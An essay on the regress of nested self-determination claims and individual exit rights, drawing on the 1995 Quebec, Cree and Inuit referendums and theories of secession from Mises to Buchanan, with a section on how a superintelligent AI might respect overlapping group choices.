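# Individual exit rights as the limit of nested self-determination

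## Self-determination and the problem of peoples within peoples

Self-determination is the claim of a group, usually called a people, to decide its own political status and government. Colonies, national minorities and indigenous nations have all relied on it, and it has had a place in international law since 1945. A persistent problem is that peoples live inside other peoples, and the principle sets no point at which smaller groups lose the claim. If Canada may govern itself, perhaps Quebec may too, and then perhaps the Cree nation in northern Quebec.

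Some political theorists have proposed ending nested claims to self-determination at the individual, by letting communities govern themselves much as they please, provided that any member may leave. The proposal also bears on how a very powerful AI could respect the choices of human groups that overlap and disagree.

### A right without a defined holder

The founders of the United Nations wrote self-determination into its Charter in 1945 as a principle. Article 1(2) makes it a purpose of the organisation to develop friendly relations among nations on the basis of "equal rights and self-determination of peoples", and Article 55, on economic and social cooperation, repeats the phrase. Self-determination became a right in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Their identical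 first article begins "All peoples have the right of self-determination" and entitles peoples to choose their political status and direct their own development. *General Comment 12* (1984), an official interpretation of the article by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, describes this right as an essential condition of individual human rights.

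Neither the Charter nor the covenants define a people. In *Aboriginal Peoples and the 1995 Quebec Referendum*, a survey for Canada's Library of Parliament, Wherrett (1996) found no generally accepted definition elsewhere in international law. Lawyers usually look for a common language, history, culture, ethnicity, way of life or territory, together with a sense of being a group and a will to remain one. These features vary in degree and occur at every scale, so a province and a valley inside it can both have them.

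International lawyers have mostly contained this difficulty by limiting what the right entitles a people to. They distinguish external self-determination, which covers a people's status in the world and can include a state of its own, from internal self-determination, which a people exercises within an existing state. Outside decolonization, most find no general right to secede, meaning to withdraw from a state and take the territory one occupies. A 1970 General Assembly declaration protects the territorial integrity of states, but only those whose government represents the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. Colonies that became independent generally kept their colonial borders, under a rule called *uti possidetis*. These limits keep the number of new states down but don't settle which groups count as peoples.

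### Who decides who the people are

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, writing in 1956 about the doctrine that President Woodrow Wilson had brought to the peace settlement after the First World War. Jennings wrote that letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." A vote needs a list of voters, and whoever draws up that list settles much of the result in advance. Putting the list itself to a vote would require another list of voters.

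Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, asked at the time whether the president's unit of self-determination was a race, a territory or a community. The settlement gave no consistent answer. Whelan (1994), in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*, contrasts two of its borders. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, the inhabitants voted in small units, and the new frontier followed their wishes district by district. Czechoslovakia absorbed German-majority border areas whole. The Germans of Schleswig therefore counted as a people and those of Czechoslovakia as a minority, which had far weaker rights. Whelan attributes this difference to where someone drew the line. He defends Wilson against the charge of incoherence, arguing that critics looked for a right with a definite holder when the principle was a legal relation of another kind, but concedes that the principle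 contains no test for drawing the line.

Almost as soon as Finland separated from Russia, the Swedish population of the Aaland Islands sought to separate from Finland. Two commissions of the League of Nations refused them. One commission wrote that letting any fraction of a population withdraw because it wished to would be "incompatible with the very idea of the State as a territorial entity". Both commissions made an exception, as a last resort, for a state that would not or could not give its minorities just guarantees. The islanders got autonomy instead. This settlement had much to recommend it in practice, but the stated reason for refusing separation, taken alone, would also have prevented Finland from leaving Russia.

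The American political scientist Robert Dahl saw the same gap in democratic theory generally. A group can use majority rule to make decisions, but not to establish that it is the right group to make them. A smaller or larger group can therefore challenge any democratic unit's claim to decide. Suppose a city votes to close its port. The harbour district, where most people voted against closure, may object that the decision belonged to the district, while the surrounding region, which depends on the port for its living, may object that the city should not have decided alone. Each of the three may have a genuine majority, and majority rule cannot settle which majority should prevail.

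Dahl's challenge can be applied upward, to larger groups, or downward, to smaller ones. Applied downward to self-determination, it leads to a regress. A group claims the right to govern itself because it is a people and the larger body is not entitled to decide for it. Inside that group lives a smaller one with its own language, history or settled wish to be separate, and by the same reasoning the first group is not entitled to decide for the second. Each successful claim gives the next group a premise for its own. Anyone who wants to stop the regress has to name a feature that the last successful group had and the next one lacks, and the principle of self-determination does not supply one. Whether the regress extends to individuals is a further question, since a single person is not obviously a people.

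### Quebec, the Cree and the Inuit in October 1995

Three votes in one week of 1995 illustrate the regress. The Parti Québécois, which favoured independence, had won the Quebec election of 1994, and in September 1995 its government introduced a bill under which a sovereign Quebec would keep its existing borders. Those borders included the homelands of the Cree and the Inuit. Canada had transferred most of this land to the province in 1898 and 1912 without obtaining their consent, as the Cree pointed out.

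The Cree voted first, on 24 October. Their ballot asked whether they consented, "as a people", to Quebec's government separating them and their traditional territory from Canada if the province voted Yes. Many voters came in from hunting camps, and *The Crees have spoken* (Gregoire, 1995) reports that the organisers used helicopters to poll those who were too far away. Their grand chief, Matthew Coon Come, said, "We won't go." Wherrett reports that 77% of the 6,380 eligible voters took part, and that 96.3% of those who voted chose to stay with Canada.

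By Wherrett's account, the Inuit followed on 29 October with a plainer question: "Do you agree that Quebec should become sovereign?" About 75% of eligible voters took part, and 96% of them voted No, compared with 94% in a parallel vote at the time of Quebec's 1980 referendum. Windspeaker's *Quebec Inuit holding own referendum* reported that Inuit leaders had arranged the new vote to determine what would happen to Inuit territory if the province left.

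Quebec itself voted on 30 October 1995 on whether to become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership, on terms set out in the bill and in an agreement of 12 June. Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec's accession to sovereignty* records a turnout of 93.52%, with 2,308,360 votes for Yes and 2,362,648 for No. No won with 50.58% of the vote, and its margin of 54,288 was smaller than the number of rejected ballots.

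That result depends on treating the province as one electorate. By the same figures, Yes had a majority in 80 of the 125 electoral divisions. In Ungava, the northern division that includes the Cree and Inuit villages as well as mining and forestry towns, No won by only 1,209 votes. The 9,187 people there who voted Yes would have become a new minority if the north had stayed in Canada while the rest of Quebec left.

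The sovereigntists and the Cree both argued that they were a people, that a people chooses its own political status, and that no larger body could therefore settle theirs without their agreement. Quebec's government made this argument to Canada, and the Cree to Quebec. The Cree said that if Quebec could leave Canada, they could keep themselves and their land in Canada. They did not generally ask for a state of their own.

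Lucien Bouchard and Jacques Parizeau, who led the Yes campaign, denied that aboriginal peoples had the same right as Quebeckers, and the government's spokesman on native affairs told a Cree commission that Quebec could separate without Cree consent. AMMSA's *Separatists stagger toward referendum* reports a Cree complaint of a "double standard". The government had two reasons for its position. A committee of Quebec's National Assembly had defined the Quebec people as everyone domiciled in the province, which included the Cree. The Cree and Inuit had also surrendered their land rights in a 1975 agreement, in return for $232.5 million over 21 years and a measure of self-government, and Quebec proposed to take over Canada's duties under it. The Cree replied that the agreement was a treaty binding Canada, and that Quebec could not unilaterally take Canada's place in it.

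These arguments do not give Quebec all it needed. If the integrity of existing territory defeats the Cree claim, it seems it should also defeat Quebec's claim against Canada. If residence makes a people, then Canada's residents are one too. Five international lawyers who reported to the National Assembly in 1992 treated the two claims alike, concluding that neither Quebec nor its indigenous peoples had a legal right to secede. They added that secession might still happen in fact, and that the provincial borders would then become the borders of the new state. Other lawyers disputed the claim about borders, arguing that *uti possidetis* is not an established rule for the break-up of federations. By early 1996 federal politicians had taken the Cree side and were suggesting that parts of Quebec might be entitled to stay in Canada. The debate had narrowed to one question, which Wherrett records: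 "if Canada is divisible, is not Quebec divisible also?"

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, examines two other rules that theorists have offered for picking out the right electorate. The all-affected interests principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision touches. In 1995 this would have included the Cree, but also most of the rest of Canada, which had a great deal at stake. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who will have to obey the decision. It would have put all the residents of the proposed state in a single electorate, making the Cree a fraction of one per cent of it. Miller objects that this principle takes the territory as already settled, and the Cree were disputing the territory itself.

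Miller would favour units whose members are likely to treat one another as political equals and feel some solidarity, and would allow boundaries to move for that reason. This seems a more useful guide than either rule, and given the voting figures it probably helps the Cree. But somebody still has to apply it, and Miller notes that giving the task to another democratic body threatens a different infinite regress, in which each body needs a prior one to decide who belongs to it.

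### What an AI would have to settle first

Suppose people built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and it could enforce rules on any community. Many people would want it to defer to humanity's collective choices rather than impose its own. To do that, it would first need to know which collectives count.

If 27,145 of Quebec's No voters had voted Yes, the province would have had a majority for sovereignty within its existing borders, while the Cree and Inuit would have had 96% majorities against going along. An AI that recognised only the province would have overruled the Cree however they voted. An AI that recognised every group would have received conflicting instructions, since the same land cannot be both inside and outside Canada. If it ranked groups by size, Quebec would always override the Cree, and Canada would always override Quebec. Letting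 all of humanity vote on which groups count as peoples would make humanity the deciding unit, which is one of the disputed answers to the question of who should decide.

Overlapping claims to self-determination need not conflict if each group decides different subjects. In Miller's example, Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not about health services. A sensible AI could settle many competing claims by dividing up subjects in this way. The hard cases arise when two groups claim the final word on the same subject or piece of land. Human institutions can often leave such cases unresolved, as they did after No won the 1995 Quebec referendum and the parties went on holding incompatible positions. An AI with the power to enforce an answer could hardly do the same, because leaving the land with its present holder would itself be an answer.

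Individual exit is a proposed way to avoid the choice. An exit right is an individual's right to give up membership of a community and go elsewhere, without taking territory. The philosopher Robert Nozick, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas and the essayist Scott Alexander have each described a society of many different communities in which this right is central.

On one view, an individual right to leave ends the regress. An individual cannot be divided into smaller peoples and takes no land when leaving, so the authority enforcing the right need not decide who counts as a people. A Cree who could not accept an independent Quebec could move to Ontario, and a disappointed sovereigntist in Ungava could move south. Critics hold that such a right destroys collective self-rule, a group's ability to make and carry out decisions that bind its members, including those who disagreed. They argue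 that if anyone may leave to avoid a decision, it binds only those who already accept it. The Cree also voted to remain in Canada as a people on their own land, which a right to move to Ontario would not have given them.

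## The argument that carries self-determination down to the individual

The Cree vote of October 1995 had losers too. Nearly 4% of those who voted did not choose to stay with Canada, and the reasoning that the Cree had used against Quebec seems equally open to these few people against the Cree majority. In general form it runs as follows:

1. A group may govern itself because nobody may rule its members without their consent.
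2. The members of any smaller group inside it have the same claim.
3. No group is too small to have the claim, unless someone picks a minimum size arbitrarily.
4. So the claim belongs, in the end, to each person.

The argument depends mostly on consent. If a group's right comes from the consent of its members, then the right was individual from the start and the group merely pools it. The premise about size is meant to rule out the objection that some groups are too small to count. It resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand. If 18,000 people may govern themselves, then surely 17,999 may, and repeated subtraction eventually leaves one person. One can answer that arbitrary lines are sometimes acceptable, as when a country sets its voting age at 18 and not 17. But everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, whereas a community of 500 may never reach a minimum of 1,000.

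The consent premise also proves more than most separatists want. Any group that decides by majority rules its outvoted members without their consent, at least on that decision. A separatist who appeals to consent against the state therefore has trouble appealing to a majority against a dissenting district. If consent is necessary, no majority binds anyone, and if it isn't, the group needs some other ground for its claim. The conclusion also doesn't settle what the individual may do with the claim, since taking one's house and land out of the state is a much larger step than moving away.

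### Who accepts the conclusion, and who takes it as a refutation

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted it in *Liberalism* (1927), in a section that Mises Wire has republished as *The Right of Self-Determination*. Mises held that whenever the inhabitants of a territory, even a single village, vote freely to leave their state, the state must let them form a new one or join another. He thought "self-determination of nations" a misleading phrase because it suggested that a nation could claim people who did not want to belong to it. He believed that dividing Switzerland among Germany, France and Italy along exact linguistic lines would have been as gross a violation of self-determination as the partition of Poland. For Mises, the right belonged to inhabitants, and if there were any way of granting it to every individual, "it would have to be done". Only "compelling technical considerations"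 prevented this, and he gave this limit no moral weight of its own. He argued that a region needs a single administration, so the right stops at the smallest territory that can serve as an administrative unit, where the majority decides.

Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, carried the argument the rest of the way to the individual. The Mises Institute's *Secession as a Path to Self-Determination* collects the relevant passages. In 1969, backing the novelist Norman Mailer for mayor of New York, Rothbard endorsed the secession of states from the nation, neighbourhoods from the city and, "logically", individuals from the neighbourhood. In 1977 he welcomed the prospect of an independent Quebec, partly because he hoped to extend the principle from the region to the city, the block and the individual. He made the argument most briefly in his book *Power and Market*. Canada and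 the United States have no common government, he observed, yet nobody calls their relations an impermissible anarchy. He then asked why the South may not secede from the United States, New York City from its state, or each block, house and person in turn.

The comparison with Canada fairly puts the burden of argument on anyone who would stop secession short of the individual. But it assumes that what works between two large countries would also work between two houses that share a drain. This did not trouble Rothbard, because he expected private firms to sell protection along with every other service. Once each person could secede, he wrote, the state would practically have ceased to exist. He regarded that outcome as distant and in the meantime recommended secession down to the "micro-neighborhood", with contracts to give people access to and from the enclaves.

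Abraham Lincoln had used the same downward series to argue against secession. When he gave his first inaugural address on 4 March 1861, seven southern states had declared that they were leaving the Union. He reasoned that no constitution can settle every question in advance, and that on the unsettled ones either the minority or the majority must give way, or the government ends. A minority that secedes rather than give way sets a precedent that a minority of its own will later use. Lincoln therefore called the central idea of secession "the essence of anarchy". Because unanimity is impossible and permanent minority rule is unacceptable, he argued, anyone who rejects a constitutionally limited majority is left with anarchy or despotism.

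Lincoln and Rothbard agree about where the series leads, but only Lincoln takes that as a reason to reject the premise of consent. He held that a majority under constitutional restraints may rule people who voted against it, though he conceded that revolution might be justified if the majority stripped a minority of a vital constitutional right. His argument did fairly well as a prediction. When Virginia seceded, its north-western counties refused to follow and became the state of West Virginia in 1863, with Lincoln's approval. The argument is less secure as a refutation, because the disorder that would follow from acting on a moral claim may show only that the claim has to yield, not that nobody has it.

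The League of Nations rapporteurs who refused to let the Åland Islands leave Finland, in April 1921, likewise feared "anarchy in international life". According to Aarhus University, they were a former Belgian foreign minister, a former president of Switzerland and an American judge who had been ambassador to Turkey. They accepted the Finns' right to leave Russia and knew they had to distinguish the islanders' case, so they offered two differences. First, Finland was a whole people with a defined territory and a developed national life, while the islanders were a small fraction of that people, and the rapporteurs thought it evident that the two could not be treated alike. Second, Russia had oppressed Finland, but Finland had not oppressed the islanders, who could name only minor grievances.

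The remark about a small fraction only restates the view that size matters, but the remark about oppression gives a reason, which theorists have since built into a theory of secession. The rapporteurs also noted that about 350,000 other Swedish speakers lived in Finland, against 25,000 on the islands, and that most of them opposed the separation because they expected it to harm them. Some argued that fairness required a vote by all of Finland's Swedes before any vote by the islanders. Requiring consent therefore did not settle who should vote, even among people who shared a language and feared losing it.

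### Harry Beran's consent theory

The philosopher Harry Beran developed the consent premise into a full theory in *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984) and later essays. *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (Webb 2006) sets out the reasoning. Adults have moral authority over themselves, so only their own consent can make them members of an association, and Beran counts the state as one. A state has no enforceable moral claim on anyone who has not freely accepted it. If most members of a group want to leave, keeping them in the state would make their membership involuntary, so the state should normally let them go.

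A seceding territory will contain people who wanted to stay. Beran would let them vote as well. If they are concentrated in one district, that district may secede from the territory, and a town inside the district may then secede from the district. Where wishes about borders conflict, the smaller community always prevails over the larger one that contains it. Theorists call this recursive secession.

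A made-up example shows why Beran thought that repeated voting serves consent. In a province of a million people, 550,000 want independence and 450,000 do not. A single vote puts 550,000 people in the state they want. If a northern district of 100,000 is 80% against independence and votes separately to stay behind, 610,000 people get their wish: 530,000 supporters of independence in the rest of the province and 80,000 opponents in the district. If a town of 10,000 in the district favours independence by 70% and leaves in turn, the figure rises to 614,000. Voting separately never satisfies fewer people, as long as they care only about which of the two states they belong to. If two parts of a territory contain *a* and *b* people who want to leave, and *c* and *d* who want to stay, voting together satisfies the larger of *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Voting apart satisfies the larger of *a* and *c*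 plus the larger of *b* and *d*, which is always at least as many. Everyone gets their wish only when every unit is unanimous, and only a unit of one person is certain to be unanimous.

Beran did not carry the argument down to the individual. His principle covers territorially concentrated groups, and only where secession is "morally and practically possible". His 1984 article lists circumstances that may justify refusing secession. The group may be too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state. It may be unwilling to let its own subgroups secede, or may intend to oppress a subgroup too scattered to do so. Its land may lie in the interior of the existing state, so that secession would create an enclave. The land may also be essential to that state's culture, economy or defence, or contain a disproportionate share of that state's wealth. By 1998 Beran had relaxed the objection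 to enclaves and accepted that some states would contain pockets of foreign territory or tiny independent states.

Of these conditions, the one about subgroups matters most for the regress, because it makes a group's right depend on granting the same right to its subgroups. Quebec's government in 1995 would have failed this condition, since it denied that the Cree could keep their land in Canada. Other movements also fail it. In *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, Graíño Ferrer and Kühn apply it to Tabarnia, an imaginary region on the Catalan coast. Opponents of Catalan independence invented Tabarnia to demand separation from Catalonia in the language Catalan separatists had used about Spain. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn find that defenders of Catalan independence, faced with Tabarnia, fall back on the nation as the proper unit, although they had claimed to rely only on democratic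 choice.

Beran thought that repeated voting also answered Ivor Jennings's objection that someone must first decide who the people are, because the procedure always yields a definite result. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn reply that each vote still needs an area, however small, and that majority rule cannot determine that area. They seem to be right, though Beran's procedure makes a badly drawn first boundary less damaging, since people on the wrong side can propose another. But different proposals can lead to different final maps, and an organiser with a list of supporters can run a border down the middle of a street. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn also doubt that neighbourhoods reflect anyone's choice of political company, since people mostly live where they do because of family and work.

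Webb challenges Beran's premise that political membership must be voluntary. Parents cannot end their duties to a child by withdrawing consent, and a doctor's duty to a vulnerable patient rests on the patient's need rather than the doctor's agreement. If some duties bind people who never chose them, the duty to obey a reasonably just state could be one of them, and Beran needs an argument that it is not. Without one, his theory shows only what follows if the premise is true.

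Beran's theory slows the regress toward the individual but does not stop it. Beran grounds the right of self-determination in the individual but lets only territorial groups exercise it, and only practical considerations support that restriction. Mises had earlier limited the right in nearly the same way.

### Political capacity

Weltman's *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* sorts most theories of the right to secede into three kinds. Associationist theories give the right to any group that wants to rule itself, ascriptivist theories to nations, and remedial theories to victims of serious injustice. Each kind offers a possible point at which to stop extending self-determination to smaller groups and eventually to individuals.

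Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman offer the best-known associationist stopping rule in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). Under their rule, a group may secede if it can and will protect its members' human rights and respect everyone else's, and if the state it leaves can still do the same. They reject the premise about size because they hold that a group is too small when it cannot do a state's job, and that this line is not arbitrary. They also reject consent, calling a legitimate state "a nonconsensual form of association". They expected the capacity test to prevent what they call hyper-balkanization, the spread of small sovereign pockets inside existing states.

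Angell and Huseby (2023), in *Secession and Political Capacity*, argue that it would not. Altman and Wellman hold that an aggressor who prevents a people from governing itself violates that people's right but does not cancel it, so a small state's inability to defend itself cannot count against its claim. With defence set aside, schools and health care are the hardest human rights to provide, and providing them depends more on money than on population. Monaco provides them on about two square kilometres. If Jeff Bezos declared a warehouse and a hundred friends to be a state, he could fly in tutors and fly out patients. Poorer places could pool their services or buy them from a neighbour. Angell and Huseby consider the Aran valley, which has about 10,000 people, its own language and a population opposed to Catalan independence, and conclude that cooperation with other communities might well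 enable it to meet the threshold.

Someone may object that all this depends on open borders and willing sellers. Angell and Huseby reply that most existing states depend on them too, since hardly any could supply their own medicines.

Their last case is a hermit in the woods. She received her education before she withdrew, she may refuse medical treatment as any competent adult may, and she has food and water. She can therefore protect the human rights of her state's only citizen, herself. If she passes the test, an individual can hold the right of political self-determination, and Altman and Wellman must give up their thesis that a state's right cannot be reduced to the rights of its members. Their theory would become the consent theory they rejected.

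The case is strong, but it assumes that the hermit already owns her hermitage and its resources, which Angell and Huseby state only in a note. They also set aside the question of how any claimant comes to have a right to a particular territory. A state might accept everything they say about the hermit's capacity and still deny that owning land includes authority to remove it from the country. The capacity test also still excludes some people, such as a penniless parent with young children, who fails where the hermit passes because the parent cannot waive the children's schooling. The test therefore limits the regress more by wealth and circumstance than by size, and few people would want to defend that as the boundary of a political right.

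Angell and Huseby welcome the permissive result, all else being equal. They argue that forced membership is objectionable for much the same reason as annexation, though peace and stability may often outweigh that objection. They add a fairness condition that Altman and Wellman lack, which requires those who secede to leave the remaining community with as much of the relevant resources per head as they will have themselves. This would remove the usual motive for a rich enclave to secede, but it would not prevent a tiny enclave from doing so.

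### Groups whose culture shapes their members' lives

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz reserve the right to self-determination for "encompassing groups", whose culture covers many parts of life, from work and marriage to food and festivals, and shapes the tastes and options of people who grow up in it. Membership depends on being recognised as a member, not on achievement. These groups are large and anonymous, and their members identify one another by shared characteristics rather than personal acquaintance. In their view, an encompassing group may normally govern itself in a territory where it forms a substantial majority.

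This account stops the regress because a household, a chess club or one disappointed voter has no pervasive culture of its own in the required sense. Margalit and Raz reject the consent premise, since they ground the right in what membership does for people's well-being. They also reject the premise that every subgroup has the same claim. A group of dissenters who share the surrounding culture has no separate right, however sincerely they want to leave. On this view, the 4% who lost the Cree vote would have no claim unless they formed a group of the right kind.

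Margalit and Raz stop the regress before it reaches the individual, but they don't say which of two nested peoples should prevail. Quebeckers and the Cree are both plausible encompassing groups, as are the Catalans and the people of Aran. Requiring a territorial majority rules out some groups but leaves open which territory counts. The Cree are a tiny minority in Quebec but the majority in the land around their villages.

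Their rule also has a drawback, because it gives someone who finds the inherited culture oppressive no share in the right except through the group. A defender can reply that this person has other rights, including a right to leave, and that self-determination need not provide every protection. How much a culture's self-rule is worth to the group as such, apart from its members' individual interests, is a separate question.

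### Secession only as a remedy for injustice

Allen Buchanan's *Secession* (1991) is the main source of the remedial view. Tomasi reviews its arguments in detail in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*. Buchanan thinks the strongest ground for secession is recovering territory that a state took unjustly, as the Soviet Union took the Baltic republics. He thinks a group may also secede to save its members from extermination by the state, even if it had no earlier title to the land. He allows secession to preserve a culture, but only under five conditions. The culture must be in real danger, lesser protections must be inadequate, the culture must meet minimum standards of justice, the new state must respect basic rights and permit free exit, and neither the old state nor anyone else may have a valid claim to the territory. He expects groups will rarely satisfy all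 five.

Buchanan denies that lack of consent is enough to justify secession. People who live under a just state and simply want another one have no right to take territory from it, however many they are. This stops the regress, because one group may have suffered an injustice and the next may not. In 1995 the Cree could cite the transfers of their homeland to Quebec without their consent, while Quebec's government would have needed to cite a comparable wrong by Canada against Quebeckers. A remedial theorist could therefore support one claim and not the other without comparing the size of the two peoples.

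Buchanan's argument stops the regress only as far as people agree about injustice, and they disagree about it almost as much as about peoplehood. Rectifying past wrongs requires choosing a date from which to count them, and nearly every border is the result of an earlier conquest. Injustice also has no minimum size, since a state can persecute one village or one person. The usual remedy for a persecuted individual is asylum somewhere else, not a private country, but Buchanan needs a further reason to explain why.

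Buchanan's case against individual secession is partly conceptual. He defines secession as collective action and says nobody can describe an individual's part in it without mentioning the group, so the right must belong to the group. Tomasi answers that nobody can describe a marriage without mentioning the couple, yet people need only individual rights to marry. The members of a group could each hold a right to secede and decide to use it together. This seems correct, so Buchanan's case has to rest on the requirement of injustice.

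Buchanan's more practical worry behind this is that secession rights could pass from large groups to small ones and then to individuals, until the result is "Everyman's yard his country". He avoids this by limiting the right to cases of injustice. Tomasi instead argues that few people would secede, because leaving is burdensome and cooperation is useful. He still sees a benefit in recognising the right, because citizens who may secede but choose to stay take responsibility for what their state does. This benefit is most plausible where people could really leave, because when leaving is too burdensome, staying is little evidence of what people think of their state.

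Weltman drops consent more completely than Buchanan does. On his theory, a group may secede only if the new borders would make the world more just, judged by duties owed equally to all human beings. California might have a case if independence led it to open its borders to migrants, even though the United States has not oppressed it. A rich district that wanted lower taxes would have no case. Weltman concedes that this is hardly a right, since it disappears whenever secession would not help. The theory cannot start a regress, because wanting to be separate gives nobody a claim to secede.

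### An individual choice of community without new borders

International lawyers have also extended part of self-determination to the individual, without affecting territory. As Yugoslavia broke up, the European Community created the Yugoslavia Peace Conference Arbitration Commission, a panel of five constitutional judges chaired by Robert Badinter of France, to advise its peace conference. Serbia asked whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, as one of Yugoslavia's constituent peoples, had a right to self-determination. The commission answered in *Opinion No. 2* (1992), dated 11 January.

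The commission held that self-determination must not change the frontiers that existed at independence unless the states concerned agreed. Inside those frontiers, the Serbs had the rights of a minority, including recognition of their identity. The commission then used the common first article of the two 1966 covenants, which gives self-determination to "all peoples", to derive each person's right to choose which ethnic, religious or linguistic community to join. It added that one possible consequence was that the republics might agree to let Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia hold the nationality of their choice.

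Pellet, in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, considered this fundamental because it separated nationality from territory. A person could declare themselves a Serb and still vote in local elections in Bosnia, without Bosnia losing any land. LSE's *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession* says a change of vocabulary made this move possible. When Serbia asked about a people, the commission answered in terms of communities with rights inside existing states.

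Beran also used Yugoslavia as an example. He thought repeated local votes would have led many Serbian communities in Bosnia and Croatia to join Serbia, and some Croatian ones to join Croatia. He would have changed the borders to fit the people, whereas the commission kept the borders and let individuals change their formal membership. The commission's approach applies directly to individuals, without the need to identify intermediate groups, but it gives them much less. A Serb in Zagreb could choose a community and perhaps a passport, but would still live under Croatian law. The approach therefore no longer offered freedom from rule without consent, the starting point of the four-step argument.

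### If the technical obstacles disappeared

Mises wrote in 1927 that individual self-determination would be obligatory if it were possible, and that only technical considerations made it impossible. A superintelligence might remove those obstacles, though this is an inference from his text, since he had no such system in mind. If an AI could run courts, policing, schooling and insurance for each person separately at little cost, and keep track of which rules applied to whom on a crowded street, anyone who holds Mises's position would seem bound to let each person choose a government, even if neighbours chose differently.

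Several other stopping places would fail with it. Beran's requirement that a group be large enough to carry a state's responsibilities would exclude nobody. Angell and Huseby already allow small claimants to meet the capacity test with outside services, and if an AI offered those services to everyone, the penniless parent would pass as easily as the hermit. High costs would no longer keep individual secession rare, as Tomasi expects. The positions of Lincoln, Buchanan, and Margalit and Raz would survive, because each denies that a person's refusal of consent is enough to end a government's authority, however easy small units are to administer. Better technology would therefore make it harder to justify accepting the consent premise while stopping at the village on practical grounds.

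Not everything Mises put under technical considerations seems to be technical, though. One household on a river may want it dammed while another wants it left undammed. An AI could predict the effects exactly and arrange compensation, but it could not give each household the river it wants, and if it decided between them it would be governing both. Lincoln made a related point about the states, which could not move away from each other as a divorced couple can. Education, contracts and insurance could become matters of individual choice on a scale Mises thought impossible, but land, water and noise would still need rules that bind people who voted against them, unless those people move away.

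## Leaving, seceding and opting out

A person might claim any of three rights in the name of individual self-determination: to move away, to take their land out of the community, or to stay on their land under somebody else's rules. Each would leave very different people in charge of the land.

Suppose a farmer lives in a religious valley that governs itself inside a larger country. The valley council forbids work on the holy day, collects a tenth of every harvest for the temple and decides what the school teaches. The farmer grew up there but has lost her faith and rejects the council's law. She owns her farm under that law, draws water from a shared channel and owes money to the valley's bank. She could leave (exit), declare the farm an independent state (secession), or stay and ask for another authority's law to apply to her (opting out).

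### Leaving the valley

An exit right lets the farmer end her membership and leave the valley. The council must not stop her, punish her for going or make her ask permission. The farm stays under valley law. She may sell it, or rent it out if the valley allows absent owners, but whoever works it must still rest on the holy day and give the tithe. If the valley held its land in common, she might leave with nothing. She still owes any tithe already due, and she still owes her bank loan, because moving doesn't cancel her promise to the lender.

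John Locke drew much the same line in the seventeenth century, in a passage that Leslie Green quotes in *Rights of Exit* (1998). Someone who has accepted a government only tacitly, by holding land under it, may give up the land and join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one in empty places, but the government keeps its jurisdiction over the land. Locke thought people who had consented expressly were bound until the government dissolved, so a farmer who had sworn an oath to the valley would have had to stay a member.

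It is less clear whether she owes the valley anything beyond her ordinary debts. Sam (2021), in *The Right of Exit*, argues that emigrants can harm a community in similar ways to secessionists. Both may escape duties to poorer neighbours, keep the benefit of schooling that others paid for, and use the threat of leaving to get their way in politics. Yet international law treats them differently depending on whether they claim territory. Sam would let legitimate states tax their emigrants' worldwide income to recover large, unjust losses. Where no such tax would work, Sam would let those states restrict departure by the mildest effective means. The United States already taxes certain expatriates as if they had sold their assets on departure.

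Sam calls the usual emphasis on territory "a sort of fetishism for one particular type of capital". A surgeon's skills may well be worth more to the valley than a hill farm, which is a good reason to think that leavers can owe something. It is a weaker reason to hold people back, because the valley can keep its land without confining anybody, but it can keep the surgeon's skills only by making the surgeon stay.

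### Declaring the farm independent

A right to secede would give the farmer much more. She could make the law on her farm, turn away the council's judges and tax collectors, and decide who may enter. The valley and the country around it would have to treat her fence as a border. According to Allen Buchanan, as described in Tomasi's review, an emigrant disputes only the state's authority to control who leaves, whereas a secessionist disputes its authority over a group and the territory that group occupies. Buchanan uses "secessionists" only for groups and calls people who claim such a right alone "individual independents".

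The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes two meanings of a "right to secede." It may be only a permission, in which case the farmer does no wrong by declaring independence, but the council may also do no wrong by ignoring her. It may instead be a claim-right, which obliges others not to interfere. A province with an army might manage with a permission, but a single household needs the claim-right because it could never hold off the rest of the valley by itself.

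Secession also makes debts harder to settle. The farmer would still owe the bank, but the bank could no longer ask a valley court to seize the farm, because only her own court would have authority there. She and the council would also have to divide any public debt the valley had, perhaps for the water channel. Wellman compares a rich region's departure to a divorce, in which the richer spouse may leave but may have to support the poorer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a court can make a divorced spouse pay, while no effective agency can make a new state pay, and the farmer's bank would face the same problem with an ordinary loan.

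### Staying under another law

If the farmer opts out, she keeps her house and fields, and some or all of the council's rules stop applying to her. Her neighbours must let her remain and must stop enforcing those rules against her. The farm doesn't become foreign territory. She must still pay what she already owed, but she owes no further tithe.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer defended the starkest version of the right to exit in *The Right to Ignore the State*, a chapter of his 1850 book *Social Statics*. He regarded government as an agent that people employ for their mutual protection. If A and B agree to employ an agent and C dissents, C is not a party to the agreement, and he thought the same principle applied to three million people as to three. Spencer concluded that anyone may stop paying the state and give up its protection, a condition he called "voluntary outlawry". He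 argued that this wrongs nobody, because the person who withdraws is merely passive. He also thought that people who admired the religious Dissenters for refusing to pay for the established church could not consistently condemn the same refusal in civil matters.

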